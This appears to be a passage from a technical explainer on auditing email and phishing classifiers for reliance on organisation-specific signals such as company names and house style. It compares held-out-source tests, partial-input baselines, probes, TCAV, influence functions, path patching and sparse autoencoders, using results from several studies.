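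| Held-out source | Emails | AUC, all 14 categories | AUC, 11 categories | Change in AUC | Accuracy, 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 32,670 | 0.805 | 0.622 | −0.183 | 56.4% |
| Enron | 28,307 | 0.617 | 0.699 | +0.082 | 62.7% |
| SpamAssassin | 5,649 | 0.679 | 0.678 | −0.001 | 64.8% |
| Nigerian Fraud (all malicious) | 3,229 | – | – | – | 77.3% |
| Ling-Spam | 2,854 | 0.754 | 0.843 | +0.089 | 76.9% |
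| Nazario (all malicious) | 1,523 | – | – | – | 28.7% |

The full model and the smaller model without the three categories both had an average AUC of 0.71 over the four new sources that contained both classes. The categories improved the score on the random split but not the average on new sources, so the researchers had some reason to suspect them. The smaller model's AUC on a random split of the same cleaned data was 0.73, so its gap between familiar and new sources was about 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the full model. The gap narrowed because the score on familiar sources fell, which doesn't help a new company.

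Some of the original gap may also come from pooling the sources, as in the pneumonia study. Hamid and colleagues don't report AUCs within each source for the random split, so we can't tell how much.

The three categories added 0.18 to AUC on CEAS, whose mail the model had never seen, possibly because its legitimate mail also contains a lot of technical discussion. Removing them helped on Enron and Ling-Spam and made almost no difference on SpamAssassin. With only four sources, a 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −0.2 to +0.2, so the data are compatible with a large improvement or a large reduction. The coefficient of −38.14 gave the auditor a good reason to investigate the category but could not establish whether removing it would help.

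The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully independent, because they chose the categories using data from all the sources. They also wrote the word lists after reading sample emails, and they don't say whether they excluded emails from the held-out source. Both choices probably make the results somewhat better than they would be for an unfamiliar company.

The Nazario result is the most worrying because the filter caught only about 30% of those phishing emails, compared with 86% of malicious emails on the random split. The researchers conclude that the model still ranks emails usefully but that its threshold doesn't carry over. That may be true of other sources, but there is no AUC to support the claim about ranking for Nazario.

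The ranking itself may have failed there. The model treats words such as "risk", "problem" and "error" as signs of safe mail because they are common in office and technical email. Phishing emails that warn of a suspended account use similar words. Hamid and colleagues suggest that such phishing is underrepresented in their data, which is largely spam and advance-fee fraud.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the words themselves, which was 98.5% accurate on a random split. Testing on held-out sources matters more for this classifier than for the other one, because its input includes company names, staff names and every other token that might identify a source. The researchers never ran that test, so the classifier's accuracy at a new company is unknown.

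### What a drop on a new source leaves open

A held-out source differs from the training data in many ways besides the organisation's name. Its topics, dates, email lengths, kinds of phishing and labelling rules may also be different. A drop in performance shows that the model depends on something that did not carry over to the new source, but it doesn't identify which feature caused the drop.

New material from a source in the training data is a useful control. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, tested a neural network that an earlier study had trained on ISOT's Reuters and fake articles. It was 99.5% accurate on ISOT. They then collected 100 excerpts of real articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times* in May 2023. The network classified 72.7% of the Reuters excerpts and 67.3% of the *Times* excerpts as real.

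So most of the loss occurred even though the organisation stayed the same. Newer events, a different mix of topics and the use of excerpts are all possible causes. The further loss of 5.4 points on the *Times* was not statistically significant, but samples of 100 are too small to rule out a real difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point advantage for the *Times* to an 18-point advantage for Reuters.

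Xiao and Mayer next made half of the excerpts inaccurate by changing names, figures and verbs, while preserving the style. Classification accuracy fell to about 50% for both outlets, which is what a classifier that can't detect the changes would get. They also report very different error rates for the two outlets and conclude that house style has a strong influence.

The Reuters error rates are hard to accept, however. According to the paper, the network labelled every unedited Reuters excerpt in this second set as false, which would be 50 mistakes. But the earlier accuracy of 72.7% allows only about 27 mistakes in all 100 of the original excerpts. Unless the researchers changed something else between the two tests, one of the figures must be wrong. The overall accuracy of about 50% is still good evidence that the network can't detect altered facts, but the effect of house style remains uncertain.

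### Crossing the organisation with the label

The edited articles present false content in Reuters style, a combination missing from ISOT. An auditor can extend this idea to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the content.

Suppose the training set contains safe emails from company A and phishing emails from an archive. It then covers only two of the four combinations of source and label. The crossed test cells are the two missing combinations, phishing sent to company A and safe mail from the mailboxes that supplied the archive. A model that has learned to recognise phishing will get both right, while one that has learned to recognise the source will get both wrong.

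The average scores also show how strongly the model relies on each. Suppose the log-odds of phishing are

z = k + o × s + c × t,

where s is −1 for company A and +1 for the archive, t is −1 for safe mail and +1 for phishing, and k is a constant. Then o measures the effect of the organisation and c the effect of the content. The invented averages below show how this works.

| | Safe | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
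| Company A | k − o − c = −4 (in training) | k − o + c = −2 (crossed) |
| Archive | k + o − c = +2 (crossed) | k + o + c = +4 (in training) |

The two training cells give o + c = 4, which any split of the 4 between organisation and content would satisfy. The two crossed cells give c − o = −2. Therefore o is 3 and c is 1, so the organisation affects the score three times as much as the content. With a threshold of 0, an email with the average score for its cell gets the right label in both training cells and the wrong one in both crossed cells.

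Any three cells are enough to solve for k, o and c. The fourth can be used to check whether the two effects are additive. If they aren't, the content may matter more in one organisation's mail than in the other's, and a single pair of values for o and c would be misleading.

Real emails for the crossed cells may be hard to get. Company A's staff may have reported phishing that the auditor can use, but ordinary mail from the people who donated to a phishing archive is usually private. A language model can write the missing emails, but if it writes only those two cells, its style will distinguish them from the other two. The auditor can reduce this problem by having the model rewrite the emails in all four cells.

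The result still reflects every difference between the two sources, including age and topic. To isolate the effect of company A's name, the auditor has to change the name and nothing else, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

### Matched emails in one simulated company

Another approach is to keep the organisation the same in both classes. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* does this with a fictitious energy company called Nebulon. The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 to write the matched pairs, on subjects such as a payroll adjustment or a shared document. They revised the emails by hand and removed 23 of the 169 candidates, leaving 77 safe and 69 phishing emails.

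The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on three sets of features. The text features included the sender, subject line and body. The cue features were six yes-or-no labels, such as whether the email contained a link or used urgent language. The table shows accuracy from tenfold cross-validation, with AUC in brackets.

| Classifier | Cues only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.4% (0.894) | 75.3% (0.869) | 83.0% (0.917) |
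| Random forest | 75.4% (0.878) | 95.9% (0.994) | 96.5% (0.990) |

Thirty people who classified the same emails after a short training course were right 82.1% of the time. They recognised 88.8% of the safe emails but only 74.7% of the phishing emails. The random forest's advantage over them could come from detecting small inconsistencies, such as a sender's address that doesn't match a link, or from patterns that the language model or the human editors introduced into one class. A feature importance ranking for the forest might help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

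Matching the situations didn't make every sign of the organisation equally common in the two classes. Only 18% of the safe emails appeared to come from outside Nebulon, compared with 74% of the phishing emails. Because the text features include the sender, a classifier could treat an internal Nebulon address as evidence that an email is safe. This pattern is realistic, and perhaps legitimate for a filter at a single company, but an auditor can't assume that this dataset prevents a model from using the company's identity.

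The emails may be more useful for testing a filter trained on other data. A filter that learned to recognise Enron would gain little from doing so, because the phishing and safe emails come from the same fictional company. The auditor could count how often the filter scores the phishing email in a pair higher than the safe one. Unlike an ordinary AUC, this comparison holds the general topic nearly constant.

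An Enron-trained filter might still have a slight advantage on NEST-Phish. The researchers started from an earlier set of 40 emails, including some safe ones they had adapted from Enron's archive. Traces of Enron's wording could therefore remain in NEST-Phish, especially in the safe class. The researchers haven't tested whether classifiers trained on these emails work on real company mail.

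## Other ways to audit what a classifier has learned

A token ranking is poor at detecting house style, and it leaves out anything that isn't a token. Auditors can also look for organisation-specific signals in separate parts of the input, in the training examples that influenced a prediction, or in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the text and producing a classification.

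### Training on one part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained on a part of each example that shouldn't be enough to determine the label. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the part, such as the date, the folder name, the signature block or the punctuation.
2. Train a simple classifier on that part alone, with the same training and test examples as the full model.
3. Compare its score with the score from always guessing the more common class.

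Verma's perfect score from the subject field alone is an extreme case. A better-known example comes from the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right about 67% of the time on one popular dataset and 53% on MultiNLI, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. People had written each second sentence to fit a given label, and their wording gave the label away. Contradictions, for instance, often contained "nobody" and "never".

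The auditor needs only a view about which parts of the input should be uninformative, and can work without source labels, access to the model or a suspect token. The method suits house style well because nobody has to list the habits involved. A classifier that sees only grammatical words, punctuation and layout, much like Eze and Shamir's style program, measures how well style predicts the label.

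However, the result describes the data, and a particular model may not use every pattern in the data. In MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, also start from an assumption about where the evidence should be, but they test the trained model. They remove one patch of an image at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. An email auditor could treat the signature and legal notice as the surroundings and the sender's request as the object. The ratio becomes unreliable if removing some inside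 patches raises the confidence, because the denominator can then be close to zero.

### Probing the activations for the organisation

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations. To look for organisation-specific signals, the auditor runs emails from two companies through the trained filter, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a logistic regression to predict the company from them. High accuracy on held-out emails means the layer contains information about the company. The auditor needs source labels and access to the model, but doesn't need to know which words or habits distinguish the companies, so a probe can detect house style.

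A probe that tests whether a filter's internal representation encodes an email's source should compare emails with the same label. If all the safe emails come from Enron and all the phishing emails come from an archive, the probe can identify the source from the filter's prediction of safe or phishing alone. Comparing Enron's safe emails with another company's safe emails avoids this.

Medical image researchers have done the most work of this kind. *Pathology foundation models* are networks that turn pictures of tissue into activations for other classifiers to use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it evaluated strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. The activations grouped images by centre more strongly than by tissue or cancer type. Cancer type mattered more than centre among an image's 50 nearest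 neighbours in only one model.

Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on the verdict. Suppose a filter's last layer has two activations. The first, o, is +1 for company A and −1 for company B, and the second, c, is +1 for phishing and −1 for safe mail. The filter's score is

w₁o + w₂c.

A probe can identify the company from o with 100% accuracy whatever the weights are, even if w₁ is zero and the company has no effect on the score. Pretrained language models contain a lot of unused information of this kind, because they were originally trained to predict all sorts of text.

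Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested when hospital information reaches the predictions. They left six pathology models unchanged and trained classifiers on their activations, so a probe could have read the same information throughout. They varied only the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training set, which they measured with Cramér's V. For two hospitals and two diagnoses,

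V = √(χ²/M),

where M is the number of slides and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected with no association. V runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the hospital determines the diagnosis). The test sets always had a V of 0. As V rose in training, accuracy on these test sets fell across models and datasets, so classifiers made more use of the hospital information when it helped them fit the training labels.

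In some cases, the amount of readable information did not reliably predict the damage. KAIKO's activations encoded the hospital most strongly of the six models, and KEEP's were among the least affected. The table gives the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, on a scale where 50 is chance. ABMIL and TransMIL are two kinds of classifier that the researchers trained on the activations.

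| Cancer dataset | KEEP, ABMIL | KEEP, TransMIL | KAIKO, ABMIL | KAIKO, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 82.0 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Breast (CAMELYON16) | 54.8 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 57.5 |
| Breast (TCGA-BRCA) | 85.7 | 88.5 | 61.7 | 59.2 |
| Lung | 83.4 | 81.4 | 63.0 | 62.3 |

KEEP did far better on two datasets, as its weaker hospital signal suggests. With ABMIL, it did slightly worse than KAIKO on skin and clearly worse on CAMELYON16. This area depends on both accuracy and robustness, so KEEP's low score on CAMELYON16 may partly reflect difficulty recognising that cancer at all.

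To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the auditor can erase it and count the verdicts that change. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

Erasing can also remove useful information. Ravuru and Srivastava used a more thorough method, LEACE, to erase the directions for the patterns they had confirmed. On a related set of sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6%, while RoBERTa's fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's average shift and scale from the activations. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset. An auditor should therefore repeat the erasure with random directions and look for an effect specific to the organisation, such as the classifier catching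 more of the phishing that mentions company A.

### Testing a concept against the verdict

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) connects a probe's direction to the model's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). For an email filter, the steps are:

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as emails in company A's house style, and a set of other emails with the same label.
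2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept vector v.
3. For each email x in class k, calculate how fast the score for class k changes as the activations move along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the activations and h turns them into the score for class k.

4. Calculate the share of class k emails for which this is positive:

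TCAV = (number with S(x) > 0) / (number of emails in class k).

5. Repeat with different comparison sets, and check that the result differs from what random concepts produce.

In the two-activation example, S(x) for the company direction and the phishing class is w₁. If w₁ is zero, no email counts as positive, so the TCAV score is 0 when the classifier doesn't use the company information, even if a probe can read it from the activations. However, the score ignores the size of S(x). It would be 1 whether w₁ were 5 or 0.001, so the auditor should also report the average of S(x).

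Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures with captions printed on them, which resemble emails containing a company name. They trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the caption was wrong. They removed the captions to find out which networks depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. People who were shown maps of the important pixels correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

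The auditor has to think of a concept before testing for it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, object that such methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". Adebayo and colleagues' results support this, because TCAV exposed the hospital tag only when it was among the concepts tested. An auditor with source labels can partly avoid the problem by using a random sample of company A's safe emails as the concept and another company's safe emails for comparison. The resulting concept vector includes whatever distinguishes the two companies' emails, even habits that nobody has noticed.

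### Ranking the training examples

Influence functions look for the training examples responsible for a prediction. Koh and Liang applied them to modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The influence of training example z on test example x is

influence = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the model's error on one example, and each gradient ∇L describes how that error changes with the model's weights. H describes how the gradient of the total training error changes with the weights. A positive value means that counting z more heavily in training would increase the error on x.

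The auditor picks an email that the filter gets wrong, calculates how much each training email influenced that prediction, and reads the most influential ones. If a phishing email that mentions Enron passes as safe, and the most influential training emails are Enron memos, the name or the style is a likely cause. The auditor doesn't need a suspect token or source labels, although labels let them count how many of the top examples come from each organisation.

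Koh and Liang showed that ranking training examples by influence can reveal a problem that is hard to see in a model's coefficients. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for the feature that marked a patient as a child didn't stand out, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger one. But when the researchers ranked the training patients by their influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the 4 children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

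This is a favourable case because only four examples caused the error. If a filter learns the same association from 15,000 Enron emails, each email has very little influence, because removing it changes almost nothing. Adding up the influences for each source helps, but the formula is an approximation for small changes and may be inaccurate for a group that large. Calculating H⁻¹ also takes a lot of computation for a neural network, and faster methods compare the two gradients directly.

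The ranking doesn't identify which part of an influential email mattered. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2022) therefore combined this kind of ranking with token attributions, which highlight the relevant words in the influential examples. The choice of starting email also matters, because in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments the auditor needed a test image that contained the signal.

### Clustering the attributions

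A classifier may use several strategies for one class, and a ranking averaged over the class blends them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, separated the strategies by clustering attributions. They calculated a map of the important pixels for each picture in a class, shrank the maps to the same size, and grouped similar ones. A person then looked at a few examples from each group.

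They applied this to an older kind of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. For pictures of horses, the groups revealed four strategies. One used the horse and its rider, another used hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two used a photographer's source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. When the researchers removed it from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

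To audit an email filter, the auditor can list the token attributions for each email and cluster the lists within one class. The filter might rely mostly on "enron" and "houston" for one group of safe emails, and on "meeting" and "attach" for another. The auditor doesn't need source labels or a suspected signal to begin. If labels are available, the auditor can count the emails from each source in each group to see whether the filter handles one company's mail differently. The method can fail if every safe email comes from the same company and the filter relies on the same habits in all of them, because the emails may then form a single group, leaving no other group for comparison.

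### Tracing a name through attention heads

The methods so far treat the activations as a whole. Eshuijs and colleagues instead looked for the parts of GPT-2 that turned a planted actor's name into a verdict on a film review. They used path patching, which works as follows:

1. Take a review that contains the planted name, and make a copy with a random name of the same length.
2. Run the model on both and save the output of each internal component for the copy.
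3. Run the original again, replacing one component's output with the saved one, and measure how far the difference between the "positive" and "negative" scores changes.
4. Repeat for every component.

A few attention heads in late layers had the largest direct effects, and one head's effect was by far the largest. That head attended more to the planted name than to a random name. A second round of patching, to find what fed those heads, pointed mainly to early processing of the name. The model apparently attaches information to the name soon after processing it, and the late heads carry that information to the point where the model outputs a label.

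To check this explanation, the researchers inserted the saved outputs for the planted name into positive reviews that contained a random name. The real planted name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the inserted outputs alone lowered it by 11.0. The components they had located therefore accounted for a little over half the effect.

Path patching requires a known suspect, because the auditor has to replace it with something else. The attribution method that Eshuijs and colleagues built from their findings doesn't. It first selects the heads that push strongly towards either label, and then scores token i as

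score(i) = Σ A(i) × D(i).

The sum runs over the selected heads. A(i) is the share of a head's attention from the last position in the text that goes to token i. D(i) is how strongly the information the head would copy from token i favours one label over the other. The method left a wider gap than LIME between the scores of planted and random names, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing which names were planted.

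The researchers also switched off the heads they had identified. Adding the actor associated with the opposite sentiment to a review then lowered accuracy by 6 points on average, compared with 30 before. Accuracy on the unaltered reviews changed by less than 1 point. The remaining loss was 0.8 points for one actor and 11.3 for the other, perhaps because the researchers had used only the former to locate the heads.

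House style would probably be harder to trace. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model may gather evidence from a whole sentence at its final full stop, in which case their method would highlight the full stop. This seems more likely when the evidence is spread across hundreds of weak stylistic habits than when it is a single name.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified three heads that seemed to focus on annotations printed on chest X-rays. Switching off all three changed 10.0% of predictions over 200 images, but the rate was lower for annotated images (9.8%) than for normal ones (11.7%). The paper concludes that the signal is spread over more components, but the results would look the same if the model hardly used the annotations and the changes came from general damage to the network. Adding annotations to normal images and counting the changed predictions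 would help separate these explanations.

### Splitting activations with sparse autoencoders

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so a person can't give it a useful label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few components:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Here x is the activations, each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current input. b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises both ε and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any one input. Researchers call the components features or latents, and "latents" avoids confusion with the classifier's inputs. Ideally, each latent represents one thing that a person can name, such as legal language or a woman's biography.

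Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove an unwanted signal, in a procedure called SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's accuracy, by approximating what would happen if its strength were zero.
2. For each latent with a large effect, read the texts in which it is strongest and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the original data.

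They tested SHIFT on a training set as confounded as the one Kuikel and colleagues used for phishing. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. SHIFT found 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column of the table gives the share of predictions that matched the person's gender, which would be 50% for a classifier that ignored gender.

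| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant latents set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 individual neurons disabled | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no extra labelled biographies to edit it. Further training on the confounded set didn't restore its reliance on gender. Deleting "Reuters" and retraining had worked much less well. Editing the classifier this way also compares favourably with disabling neurons, since the researchers had used the balanced labels to choose the neurons.

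But the researchers had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the unwanted signal. Gender is also a common subject in text, so an autoencoder is likely to have several latents for it. An auditor judging latents for an unfamiliar company's staff names or legal notice would have a harder job.

### Later tests of autoencoders

Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the score as

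(A_edited − A_original) / (A_ideal − A_original),

where A is accuracy and the ideal classifier learned from the intended labels directly. The first edit in the table would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and disabling neurons would score 0.44. The best autoencoder can depend on the language model. *Aligned Training* (2026) found that its new training method always beat the standard one on a Pythia model, but on Gemma 2 2B the standard method was slightly better when few latents were active.

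The benchmark uses gender labels to choose which latents to remove. A high score therefore shows that an autoencoder can isolate a signal somebody has already named, which is easier than discovering an unnamed one, as SHIFT was meant to do. An email auditor with source labels could choose latents in the same way. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects every latent whose average strength is higher by some margin when the spurious cue is present. *EXPOSE* (2026) trains a linear classifier on the latents to tell two scanners apart, then masks the latents with the largest weights. It uses pairs of images of the same tissue, one from each scanner, so differences in the tissue can't influence the choice. An auditor could similarly pair each email with a version rewritten in another company's style.

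Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a spurious signal in a dataset of human and AI-generated text. One autoencoder latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers also found this signal without an autoencoder. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the language model's activations and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where it too responded most strongly to punctuation. An auditor can use this simpler method with any model whose activations are available.

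Adding autoencoder-based probes to the available methods slightly lowered average performance across 113 classification datasets. Some latents were also narrower than their labels suggested. One that detected "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether sparse autoencoders reliably find the directions present in a model's activations. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, even though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones. The partly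 random ones scored 0.87 on how well their latents could be explained, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. A company name that rarely occurs in an autoencoder's training text may therefore have no latent of its own, and a convincing label is weak evidence that a latent matches a real feature of the model.

Switching off one latent can be misleading. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight latents one at a time throughout each image, and the score for the correct class fell by an average of only 0.098. The evidence was spread over many latents, as it would be for house style. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found latents that affected the output although a probe implied little or no effect. Nearly all of them were never active at the last token, the only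 position the probe read. Such a probe could also miss a company name in the middle of an email.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that needs no autoencoder or source labels. It finds the directions in which a model's weights changed most during fine-tuning, and the auditor inspects these and decides whether any represents a spurious signal. The paper proves that this can recover the signal under certain assumptions, but the guarantee becomes uninformative when they fail, for example when the correlation is natural. The paper presents this as an advantage because the method then produces no false claim, but an auditor who can't check the assumptions still doesn't know whether the model has learned a spurious signal.

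### Choosing a combination

The table compares these methods with the ones in earlier sections. "Internals" means activations, gradients or weights.

| Method | Must the suspect be known? | Source labels needed? | Internals needed? | Can it detect house style? | Reliance or association? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | No | No | Depends on the score | Poorly | Suggests reliance |
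| Masking or swapping | Yes | No | No | Only by rewriting whole emails | Reliance |
| Deletion with retraining | Yes | No | No, but needs the training data | Indirectly, if the score stays high | Whether other tokens can replace the suspects |
| Held-out-source test | No | Yes | No, but needs retraining | Yes, mixed with other differences | Reliance on something that doesn't carry over |
| Partial-input baseline | Only which part to test | No | No | Yes | Association |
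| Organisation probe | Only the organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Association, unless followed by erasure |
| TCAV | Yes, with examples | Only if the concept is an organisation | Yes | Yes, with suitable examples | Reliance, but not its size |
| Influence functions | No | No, but useful | Yes | Partly | Reliance on training examples |
| Attribution clustering | No | No, but useful | Depends on the score | Partly | Suggests reliance |
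| Path patching | Yes | No | Yes | Untested | Reliance |
| Attribution from attention heads | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Suggests reliance |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | Yes | Possibly, if latents capture it | Reliance, after switching latents off |

An auditor with source labels should start with the held-out-source test, because it measures how much performance the classifier would lose at a new company. Ranking tokens separately for each source then suggests which names to swap or delete. If the held-out score stays low after those edits, a probe trained to distinguish safe emails from two companies can check whether the model still represents the organisation. Erasing the probe's direction, with random directions as a control, tests whether that representation affects the verdicts.

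Without source labels, the auditor can find suspect names by combining a token ranking with attribution clustering, then test whether the filter relies on them by masking them in safe emails and inserting them into phishing emails. A partial-input baseline on style alone can estimate how much house style could contribute. Ravuru and Srivastava's search for patterns can add suspects that aren't single words, but they say it can't detect style or topic as a whole. If the filter is a neural network and a suitable autoencoder exists, SHIFT is worth trying as an extra source of suspects.

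An auditor can often recover some source labels from file names, email headers or the documentation of the original datasets. A few hundred labelled emails from two companies are enough to try a probe and to check whether the clusters correspond to organisations.
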